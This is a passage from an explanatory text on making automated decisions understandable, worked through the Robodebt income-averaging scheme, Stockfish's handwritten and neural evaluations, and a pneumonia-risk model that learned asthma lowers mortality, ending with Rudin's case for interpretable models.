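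Suppose a worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the financial year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The employer gives the tax office only a total for the year. Under this example's invented rules, which are simpler than the real ones, the full payment is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 100 dollars.

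```
income for the year      13 × 2,000            = 26,000
averaged income          26,000 / 26           =  1,000 a fortnight
reduction in benefit     0.50 × (1,000 − 100)  =    450
recalculated benefit     500 − 450             =     50
apparent overpayment     500 − 50              =    450 a fortnight
debt                     13 × 450              =  5,850
```

With the penalty, the worker appears to owe 6,435 dollars, although every payment was correct.

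This six-line trace is enough to answer the process question. The counterfactual question is just as easy, though the answers are odd. If the employer had stated that the job lasted only half the year, the software would have assigned 2,000 dollars to each fortnight worked and nothing to the others, and would have found no debt. It would also have found no debt if the worker had earned only 2,600 dollars before losing the job, because the average would have been 100 dollars a fortnight. So the debt depends on how precisely the employer's payroll office filled in the dates, and on wages from months when the worker was not claiming anything.

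A second worker earns 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, claims benefits for the second half and falsely reports no income. Centrelink really has overpaid this person by 5,850 dollars. But the software receives the same yearly total, dates and reports for both workers, so their traces are identical. No calculation on those figures alone could tell the two apart, and a neural network would have had the same problem, however well trained. It might have learned from past reviews how often such a mismatch reflects a real overpayment, which would help officers choose which files to check. The officers would still have had to find out what each person earned in each fortnight.

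Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Under the same invented rules, someone who earns 200 dollars every second fortnight without reporting it should lose 50 dollars of benefit each time. Their average income is 100 dollars a fortnight, so the software would detect no overpayment.

The method works for people with steady pay, but Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister that many recipients do not have it. The policy expert Peter Whiteford writes in ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that Australia has changed its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. The government was therefore encouraging the kind of irregular income that its formula got wrong.

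### What recipients could see

The department could have shown each person a calculation like the one above, but its debt notices did not explain how it had calculated the amount. According to the Commission, this made the notices impossible to understand. They mentioned a right to a review, but it is hard to dispute a calculation without seeing it. The department could have met even a legal duty to give reasons, such as European and American lenders have for some credit refusals, with only a few lines of arithmetic.

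The earlier letters asked people to check the employer's figure, and some confirmed it because it was their correct income for the year. The letters did not warn them that the software would then spread this income over fortnights when they had not worked. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

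Recipients who disagreed had to prove what they had earned, sometimes five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since closed. Many people never replied. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% made contact, so the department had reason to expect it would average the income of most of the others.

Deanna Amato was one of the people who did not reply. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes her case. She had received benefits while studying. Centrelink averaged her income for 2011–12, concluded that she had under-reported her earnings from April to June 2012, and raised a debt of 2,754 dollars. It sent eight letters to an old address, which she had no duty to update because she no longer received benefits. She learned of the debt only when Centrelink took her entire tax refund of 1,709.87 dollars. After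 she went to court, Centrelink used its legal powers to get records from her former employer and her bank, and calculated that it had overpaid her by 1.48 dollars.

Amato's lawyers argued that if a calculation is inaccurate, a person's failure to respond cannot turn it into proof of a debt. The government had a 2017 legal opinion that the department could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given a chance to provide better information and had not done so, but the opinion cited no legislation or case law for this. Amato's lawyers had the much stronger argument. Silence might be some evidence against a person who has read the letters, but Centrelink did not know whether she had received them, and sending eight letters added no information to its average about her income in each fortnight.

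### Officials who read the rules and approved them

People who knew how the formula worked disagreed about it. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that". By the end of May that year, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined the program's rules in April 2017 and was satisfied that they correctly reflected the law and that the debts were accurate based on the available information.

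The Ombudsman had found many technical faults. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. A programmer could look for these bugs in a trace because the program was doing something its designers had not intended. The averaging, however, worked as designed. Its arithmetic could fairly be described as "accurate based on the available information", but the law required the calculation to use what people had earned in each fortnight, and the available information did not include that.

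This was more than a failure to read the rules properly. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had given the Ombudsman the favourable opinion from 2017. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, the department handed over a contradictory opinion from 2014, with an explanation for the contradiction that, according to the Commission, was untrue.

In that 2014 opinion, the department's lawyers had pointed out that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy advice from the same time added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. Unlike the reasons behind many of MYCIN's rules, the main objection to this formula was written down before anyone built the system. But the 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the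 department assessed income.

A trace could not have revealed any of this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Publications* page lists maps in which the consultancy Deloitte followed the data from the tax office to the debts. To find out why officials thought they were allowed to use the data this way, the inquiry needed their briefings, legal opinions and evidence.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended that every new policy proposal put to Cabinet include a statement of whether it needs a change in the law, along with any legal advice on that question. The Ombudsman's report suggests that publishing the rules would not be enough by itself, since an investigator who had access to them still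 approved the averaging.

### One ruling for hundreds of thousands of debts

The program continued despite the tribunal's decisions. The department corrected the individual cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because first-level decisions were not public. After September 2016 it was sending 20,000 notifications a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

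In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared. The government conceded Amato's case that November. According to Murphy's summary of the agreed declarations, the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied them that Amato owed the debt. Information Age's *court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the stronger statement that the conclusion was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". The court did not hold a full hearing on the point because the government had conceded.

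Amato's case concerned one debt, but a class action soon extended the result to everyone in her position. In 2021 the court declared that a decision to raise a debt was invalid if it met all of these conditions:

- the person's benefit depended on their fortnightly income;
- the government assumed that they had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported;
- it relied only on tax office data for this, with no evidence of steady earnings or other support;
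- it got the fortnightly figure by averaging income over a longer period.

The program's simplicity helped the court. The software had treated everyone's income in the same way, so the court could describe the fault once, without working out what each of several hundred thousand people had earned in 2012. If the program had been a neural network, lawyers could still have shown that it received no fortnightly pay records, but they would have found it harder to describe its method so briefly.

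The declaration left open whether people owed money. The government argued that some of the people suing had received too much, even though its original calculation was invalid. The second worker in the example, for instance, owes exactly what the faulty method claims. The department had later recalculated some debts from payslips or bank statements, and had used such records from the start for others. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action received no payment from the 2021 settlement, because their debts ended up resting on such records and, where the department had first used averaging, it had not taken more than they owed. To sort people into these groups, the government had to know how it had calculated each debt, so who received money depended partly on the method used.

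The government had already promised to refund what it had recovered through averaging and to cancel the remaining debts. The 2021 settlement added 112 million dollars, including legal costs. At the time, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the program was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

The royal commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to bring a new claim that officials had known the program was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a second settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars on top of the first, including up to 475 million in compensation. People who turned out to owe less than the government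 took from them on the basis of averaging can choose a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars or have their losses assessed individually. The settlement ended the case before a trial could decide what the officials had known. The new claim depended on what people had written to one another about whether they were allowed to use averaging. It did not require any new information about the calculation, because critics had been describing its faults to the government since at least December 2016.

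## Chess engines before and after the evaluation became a neural network

Stockfish is a free chess *engine*, a program that chooses chess moves, and it plays far better than any human. For about three years it contained two ways of judging a position, one written by people and one learned through training, and it could print both judgements side by side. The neural network took over only this task, while the rest of the program stayed largely the same. Neither MYCIN nor Robodebt had a learned counterpart doing the same job, so one can only guess what a network would have changed there.

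### Search and evaluation

An engine's *search* tries moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It can rarely follow them to the end of the game, so it stops earlier and calls the *evaluation*, a function that turns a position into one number. A positive number means White is better, and for most of Stockfish's history 1.00 meant roughly the value of a pawn.

The search assumes that each player picks the move that is best for them. Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B and looks only one reply ahead:

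```
A → Black's first reply     +0.5
    Black's second reply    −0.2    so A is worth −0.2
B → Black's first reply     −0.9    so B is worth −0.9 or less
    Black's second reply    not examined
```

A is worth −0.2 because Black would choose the second reply. Once the engine has evaluated the first reply to B, it can drop B, since no other reply could make B better than A. This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*. Pálsson (2024) estimates in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* that even with it, Stockfish evaluates about 20 million positions per move. A trace of all of them would fully answer the process question, but it would be too long for anyone to read. Players instead look at one line of play (the best move, the best reply, and so on) and the value of the position at its end.

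### A score with thirteen named parts

The older evaluation added up thirteen terms with names that chess players use. Stockfish's developers describe them as chess concepts that experts handcrafted, then tested and tuned with fishtest, the project's system for playing many games between versions. A command called `eval` printed the terms for any position. In June 2021 the developer Tomasz Sobczyk extended the command to cover the network, and his example is still on Next Chess Move (2021), a site that tests Stockfish versions. In the example, 25 pieces are on the board, Black is a pawn ahead, and it is Black's move.

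| Term | Middlegame value | Endgame value |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Queens | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Six smaller terms together | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Total (from unrounded values) | −1.03 | −2.14 |

Stockfish blended the two totals according to how much material was left, made some small adjustments, and arrived at −1.00, about a pawn in Black's favour. A club player can follow this evaluation. White's pieces have more safe squares to move to, which the mobility term counts, but Black has extra material and two *passed* pawns, which no white pawn can block or capture on their way to becoming queens. Without the score for passed pawns, the middlegame total would have been −0.24, nearly level.

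The names of the terms also partly justify the score, because chess books have long argued that passed pawns and exposed kings matter. The numbers are less well justified. If a player asks why king safety lowers White's score by 0.27 here and not 0.50, much of the answer is that versions of Stockfish with these settings won more test games. People chose what to measure but relied largely on testing to decide how much each term should count.

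In the same printout, the network gives the position +1.54, a clear advantage for White. The two evaluations disagree about who is winning.

### Inside the network

The network is an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type that Yu Nasu invented for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki (2023), Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish in 2019, and Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version to use it.

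Its inputs are yes-or-no facts such as "my king is on this square and an enemy knight is on that one". cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* counts 41,024 of them for each player: 64 squares for the king, times 641 for the other pieces (64 squares times 10 kinds of piece, plus one unused input left over from shogi). The early version then worked like this:

```
2 × 41,024 inputs
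  → 2 × 256 units    about 10.5 million parameters
  → 32 units
  → 32 units
  → 1 number         about 17,500 parameters in these last three steps
```

At most 30 of each player's inputs are "yes" at once, and most moves change only two or three, so the engine can update the first layer with a few additions and subtractions instead of recalculating it. The network still slowed Stockfish from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, but its evaluations were good enough to make up for the lost speed.

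None of the inputs is called mobility or king safety. If the network uses such concepts, they must have come from training. To create the training examples, developers had Stockfish search from millions of positions and recorded the resulting values. They then trained the network to predict those values without searching. The early searches used the hand-written evaluation to score the positions where they ended, so its terms indirectly shaped the first networks. Later networks learned from engines that already used a network.

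By 2021, the network also had eight alternative sets of final layers and used one of them depending on the number of pieces on the board. A separate path added up values for each piece on its square. This lets the `eval` command split the +1.54 into −0.57 for "material" and +2.12 for "positional" (the sum is off by 0.01 because of rounding). Both evaluations give Black a small advantage in material. The network's positional score for White outweighs it, but the printout does not break down the 2.12.

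Sobczyk's version added a counterfactual experiment that removes each piece in turn, evaluates the position again, and prints the difference. Removing White's queen lowers White's score by 12.4, while removing Black's queen lowers Black's by only 5.04. Removing Black's pawn on h4 lowers *White's* score by 1.17, although it is one of the two passed pawns that the written evaluation counts in Black's favour. This is probably because the pawn stands between Black's own rook and White's king. But without the pawn, White's king would be under attack on Black's turn, which the rules of chess never allow. The 1.17 therefore correctly describes what the network computes but may be a poor guide to the pawn's value in the game.

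### Deleting a quarter of the program

In a test of 60,000 fast games, Stockfish with the network beat the version without it 24,193 times, lost 8,543 times and drew the rest. That is a gain of about 93 points on the Elo rating scale. A second test, with more time and eight processor threads, showed a gain of 89 points.

The developers nevertheless kept the written evaluation, unchanged, for several more releases. They deleted it in 2023, and Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons. The old code had not suggested new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, as they had hoped it might. It made up roughly 25% of Stockfish and needed maintenance. By then the engine used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough evaluation would do. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo points.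 The developers called the written evaluation "probably the best of its class", but in their note they didn't discuss its value to people trying to understand a position.

The removal came in Stockfish 16.1, from February 2024. The release notes for that version announce it, and Pálsson also dates it to 16.1. The developers' note counts five releases since the network arrived, which fits versions 12 to 16. The Chessprogramming wiki dates the removal one release too early, to Stockfish 16, from June 2023.

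Since version 15.1, Stockfish has tied a score of +1 to the likelihood of winning rather than to the value of a pawn. People can check the score as a forecast against game results, but a player can't work it out by counting the pieces on the board.

### How far a line of play justifies a move

Both versions of Stockfish give a line of play, which can be a very good answer to "why?". Suppose a player wants to capture a pawn and asks why the engine prefers a quiet king move. The player enters the capture, and the engine replies with a knight move that attacks the player's king and queen at once. The king has to move, so the player loses the queen. In Miller's terms, the king move is the fact and the capture is the foil. The line shows what is wrong with the foil, and anyone who knows the rules can check every step.

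This justification is also faithful, unlike the loan officer's remark about missed payments. The engine rejected the capture because its search found that line or one like it. A line shows only one reply at each turn, so the player may suspect that White had a better defence, but can test other defences by entering them.

If every defence ends in checkmate, the justification is complete without the evaluation. Most lines end earlier, in a quiet position that the engine scores at, say, +0.60. The old evaluation could be broken down to show a player that the 0.60 came mostly from, for example, mobility. The neural network doesn't break its score down this way, though the player can still let the engine search deeper to get a longer line and a new score.

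The network's score can also reflect what a line of moves would once have shown. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) gives a position where White can attack two pieces with one knight move. The network's score reflects this threat without any search, whereas the hand-written evaluation does not reflect it until the search has played the knight move. A player who sees only the network's score gets a better judgement but less of the reason for it, though searching a few more moves will show the reason.

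### Looking for the old concepts in the network

Pálsson and Björnsson tested how well the thirteen terms of the older, written evaluation could explain the network's scores. They calculated all thirteen terms for each of 100,000 positions and looked for the weighted sum that best predicted the network's score. Such a sum reproduces the written evaluation almost by definition, but it accounted for less than 50% of the variation in the network's scores.

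They then estimated how much each term contributes to predicting each evaluation. Material contributed most to both, at 0.57 for the written evaluation and 0.41 for the network. King safety had the largest relative drop, from 0.086 for the written evaluation to 0.019 for the network. The contributions for the written evaluation add up to 1.00, as they should, but those for the network add up to about 0.75, which suggests that the terms explain three quarters of the variation rather than 50%. The paper does not reconcile the two results, so the true share is uncertain.

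The network does not ignore the king. Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions in which the two evaluations disagreed about who was better, and found that the written one often overestimated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately. In two of their examples, king safety was the term that most favoured the attacker, while the network correctly judged the defender to be slightly better. For those positions, the old printout would have shown clearly how the engine reached its score, but the engine's reasons would have been wrong. McDermott's warning about names applies here too, because "king safety" was a label for a formula about weak squares, sheltering pawns and attacking pieces that only approximated what players mean by the words.

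In a second method, *probing*, researchers record the outputs of a layer inside the network for many positions and train a small separate model to predict a concept from them. If the model succeeds, the layer contains information about the concept. In Stockfish's network, probes predicted every concept tested better from the first hidden layer than from the raw inputs. They did best on material and worst on threats and king safety.

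A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, though. To test this, Pálsson retrained Stockfish networks on data with certain features removed, such as an extra queen or a pair of bishops, and measured how much strength they lost. The losses had a correlation of about 0.7 with how accurately probes could read each feature from a normal network. The correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.92 when he instead used the difference in probe accuracy between the normal network and one trained without the feature. He plotted only six features, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a successful probe is moderate evidence that a concept matters to the engine's play.

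Results from other chess networks are mixed. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could predict many human concepts from its network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a much larger network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which are closer to the chosen move. Accuracy also fell on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position, so they suspect that some of the apparent concepts depended on familiar openings.

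Most players would like an engine's moves explained in words. The website DecodeChess offers explanations in terms of human chess concepts, but Pálsson and Björnsson found them "still somewhat rudimentary", and the company has not published its method. A player who reads there that a move "improves king safety" can check the claim on the board, but can't tell whether anything like king safety influenced the engine's choice.

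### Dividing the score among the pieces

Instead of looking for concepts, one can ask how much each piece contributes to the score. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, does this with a *feature attribution* method, one that divides a model's output among its inputs. He converts Stockfish's score into White's chance of winning, with an even position at 50%, and has the engine evaluate the position again with different pieces missing. In his simplest example, White has two rooks against Black's queen:

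| Pieces left besides the kings | White's chance |
|---|---|
| Both rooks and the queen | 50% |
| Rook on e4 and the queen | 27.7% |
| Rook on e3 and the queen | 28.3% |
| Queen only | 1.7% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Rook on e4 only | 98.3% |
| Rook on e3 only | 98% |
| None | 50% |

SHAP, the method he uses, averages the difference each piece makes over all these combinations. Each rook gets +28 percentage points and the queen −56, so they cancel out and leave White at 50%.

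A piece's share can differ from how much White's chance would fall if only that piece were removed. Removing the rook on e3 would lower White's chance by 22.3 points, from 50% to 27.7%, but the rook's share is 28 because the average also includes boards where the queen or the other rook is missing. Spinnato warns against confusing the two, and adds that many of the boards could never arise from the actual game. When Stockfish rejects a board as illegal, his program gives the move to the other player and, if that fails, enters 50%.

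In another example, White's rook is worth 56 points and Black's only 32. Spinnato explains convincingly that Black's rook is hemmed in by pawns, but he got this from looking at the board. The method produced only the two numbers, so a reader has to know chess to supply the reason, much as physicians did with MYCIN's rules.

The method also can't measure a king's contribution, because the engine can't evaluate a board with a king missing. In a game between the grandmasters Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move, but SHAP can't give the king any credit for it. Calculation time limits the method to about 14 pieces besides the kings, fewer than half the number at the start of a game. Spinnato proposes it mainly as a teaching aid and has not yet tested it with students.

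### Teaching grandmasters ideas that have no names

All these methods describe a network in terms people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They began with AlphaZero's search, comparing the line it chose with lines it rejected. At each step *t* of a line, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for a list of weights, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

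v · z(chosen line, t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, t) for every step t.

The weighted sum is therefore never lower along the chosen line. The researchers call *v* a concept because they assume it represents a goal of AlphaZero's play. For plans that avoid something, they reverse the inequality.

The procedure finds many such lists, most of them useless. To filter them, the researchers collected positions that fit each concept and used some of them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if the weaker version had rarely agreed with the full AlphaZero before training and chose better moves in the other positions afterward. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then compared the internal patterns from AlphaZero's games with those from human games, and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they were not distinctive enough.

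Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first tried to solve puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
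| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. This is good evidence that the grandmasters learned something from the lines, but it is less clear what. Schut and colleagues concede that the puzzles may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would have helped to show whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts or were just looking for strange moves, but the study didn't include one.

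The grandmasters never saw a description of any concept, because the method doesn't produce one. The researchers later tried to describe one concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for longer-term goals, but they admit that this description may not capture it. One grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on that concept and called one of its ideas "not natural". Like the physicians who followed rules they couldn't justify, a player may learn to find such moves without being able to say what they have in common.

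For a single move, the line can still supply much of the reason. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The reason for the detour appears four moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better, but White would be lost if the pawn had not moved. But the published line ends with White having traded nine points of material for six, and it does not prove that White is better there. A sceptical player would have to analyse the position further or trust AlphaZero's evaluation.

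## A pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh built several models to help doctors decide whether to treat people with pneumonia at home or in hospital. Doctors can't treat the same patient both ways and compare the results, so they need another way to judge a model's prediction that someone is safe at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients because a more readable model had produced a dangerous rule.

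### Predicting who would survive

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of them had died in hospital. Clinical experts chose 46 findings that might affect survival, such as age, blood pressure and asthma. The team built eight models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

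One model was a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Another came from a program that searches records for if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example of a rule that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. The rules look like MYCIN's, but the program found them in data instead of getting them from specialists. Anyone could read a single rule, but each of the six rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules.

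Among the patients each model rated safest, the death rate differed by less than one percentage point between models. Another measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the best networks beat logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors, by about 0.02 in AUC on these records. On a second set of pneumonia records, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

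### A true pattern and a bad reason to send someone home

On one of the two datasets, the program produced a rule that was true of the records: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and his colleagues explain that hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the others. Without it, their risk would have been much higher than average.

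The rule therefore correctly describes what happened to people who got this care. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had made them look safe.

Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the team could fix it by changing one weight. Caruana and colleagues write that the neural networks had "certainly" learned it too. This is a reasonable inference, but they do not report a test. They could easily have entered the same patients with and without asthma and compared the predictions, much as Stockfish's `eval` command removes one chess piece at a time.

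The team also knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. It was more worried about similar errors that nobody had thought of. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. Switching each of the 46 findings on and off would have caught some of these errors, but a network can treat a finding differently depending on the others, and 46 findings already make 1,035 pairs. The team went ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression.

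### One curve for each finding

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a *generalised additive model*. This is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to read its whole calculation. It has a separate function for each finding and adds up their values:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and b is a baseline that reflects the average risk. The left side is the *log odds*, which the model converts back into a probability. Each f is a straight line in logistic regression but can be any curve in a generalised additive model. The curve for age is flat up to 50, climbs steeply between 66 and 90, and then levels off.

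To fit the curves, the training program builds many small decision trees, each of which uses one finding to correct part of the remaining error. The corrections based on age add up to the age curve, and the other curves are formed the same way. The program then searches for pairs of findings that together account for some of the error that is left. For pneumonia, it added 10 pairs to the 46 single findings, and people can view each pair as a coloured grid.

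Suppose a 40-year-old with asthma has a temperature of 42 °C. In the table below, the asthma values are invented, the others are close to the published ones, and the remaining terms are assumed to cancel out.

| | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Temperature | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
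| Total | −1.77 | −1.47 | −1.17 |
| Risk of death | 14.6% | 18.7% | 23.7% |

Anyone can answer the process question from the first column, and the counterfactual question by changing an entry and adding up again. The other two columns show the repairs Caruana and colleagues propose. Removing a curve does not raise or lower the predictions overall, because every curve averages zero across the training patients.

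Choosing the new value is harder because these records include nobody who was treated at home, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous asthma is for patients at home. A clinician would have to supply the +0.30, much as XPLAIN's developer had to type in the size of each dose reduction. Retraining the model without the asthma column might not fix the problem, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from a related finding such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves can change when someone adds or removes a finding.

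### Where the explanation came from

The model contains one value for patients with asthma and one for those without it. None of the 46 findings recorded whether a patient had been in intensive care, so even a perfect reading of the model could not have shown why asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. The model made the asthma term easy to find, but only people who knew how hospitals treat asthma could recognize that it was wrong for this purpose, and why.

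Other terms still lack a confirmed explanation. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get earlier or more aggressive care, but say someone needs to check. Predicted risk jumps at age 67, possibly because people retired and changed their health insurance, and again at 86, where the jump may be an accident of the data. A clinician who edits such terms by intuition could remove a real danger sign, because a plausible explanation can be wrong, as it was for the medical students who believed that bacteria "eat" glucose.

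The curves helped expose a fault in the data. The heart rate curve was so oddly shaped that the researchers checked the records and found no values between 40 and 120. The database had stored normal heart rates as zero, the same value it used for missing readings.

Reading every term is only practical in a fairly small model. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They list the terms in that model that contribute most to one patient's risk, but an error like the one about asthma could easily be in a term that contributes less.

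### Rudin's argument against black boxes

The pneumonia team gave up some accuracy to get a model it could read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this sacrifice is often unnecessary. She calls a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Many researchers leave such a model in place and build a second one to explain its outputs. Rudin objects that the second model can't be entirely faithful to the first, because if it were, nobody would need the first. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the user can't tell which ones.

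She would rather build an interpretable model from the start. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A short list of rules that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida, is about as accurate there:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male               → predict arrest
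else if age is 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences   → predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences            → predict arrest
else                                          → predict no arrest
```

A judge can easily see that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and can take it into account. COMPAS ignores it too, but according to Rudin, many judges may not know this. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

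Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. Like the Robodebt recipients, defendants can't check even a simple calculation if someone withholds it from them.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that good interpretable models exist. A limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well. If that group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This isn't guaranteed, and she concedes that finding such a model can take a lot of computing and expert time. She proposes that governments ban black boxes for some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

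### What readability costs in accuracy

The results on the pneumonia records support Rudin. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests, two methods that combine many decision trees and are hard to read. Caruana said in a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the additive model also matched the best neural networks from the 1990s on these data. Rudin reports a similar experience from a project on electrical failures in New York, where the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but understanding the results and then correcting the data improved the predictions significantly.

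More recent comparisons on *tabular* data, which has a row for each case and a column for each finding, have produced less uniform results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines, a type of generalised additive model, as competitive with random forests and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but the methods had no predictable ranking at sorting cases into classes. Someone who wants an interpretable classifier may therefore have to try several.

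The simplest models sometimes do very badly. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets, using a score for which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression gets 0.358 and XGBoost gets 0.974. A neural network designed to be interpretable gets 0.955, the same as an ordinary network. On the other six, the two networks score within 0.01 of each other. But XGBoost scores higher than the interpretable network on six of the seven datasets, once by 0.064.

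The black boxes now also include tabular foundation models, neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions about a new one without the usual training. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that on four datasets they typically gained less than one percentage point over boosted trees. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a broader benchmark on which a newer foundation model, TabPFN-2.5, substantially outperforms carefully tuned tree models. If that holds up, interpretable models that only match boosted trees no longer match the best models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a foundation model that performs as well as opaque ones on 55 datasets and whose final step people can inspect,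 though this shows them much less than a model whose every curve they can read.

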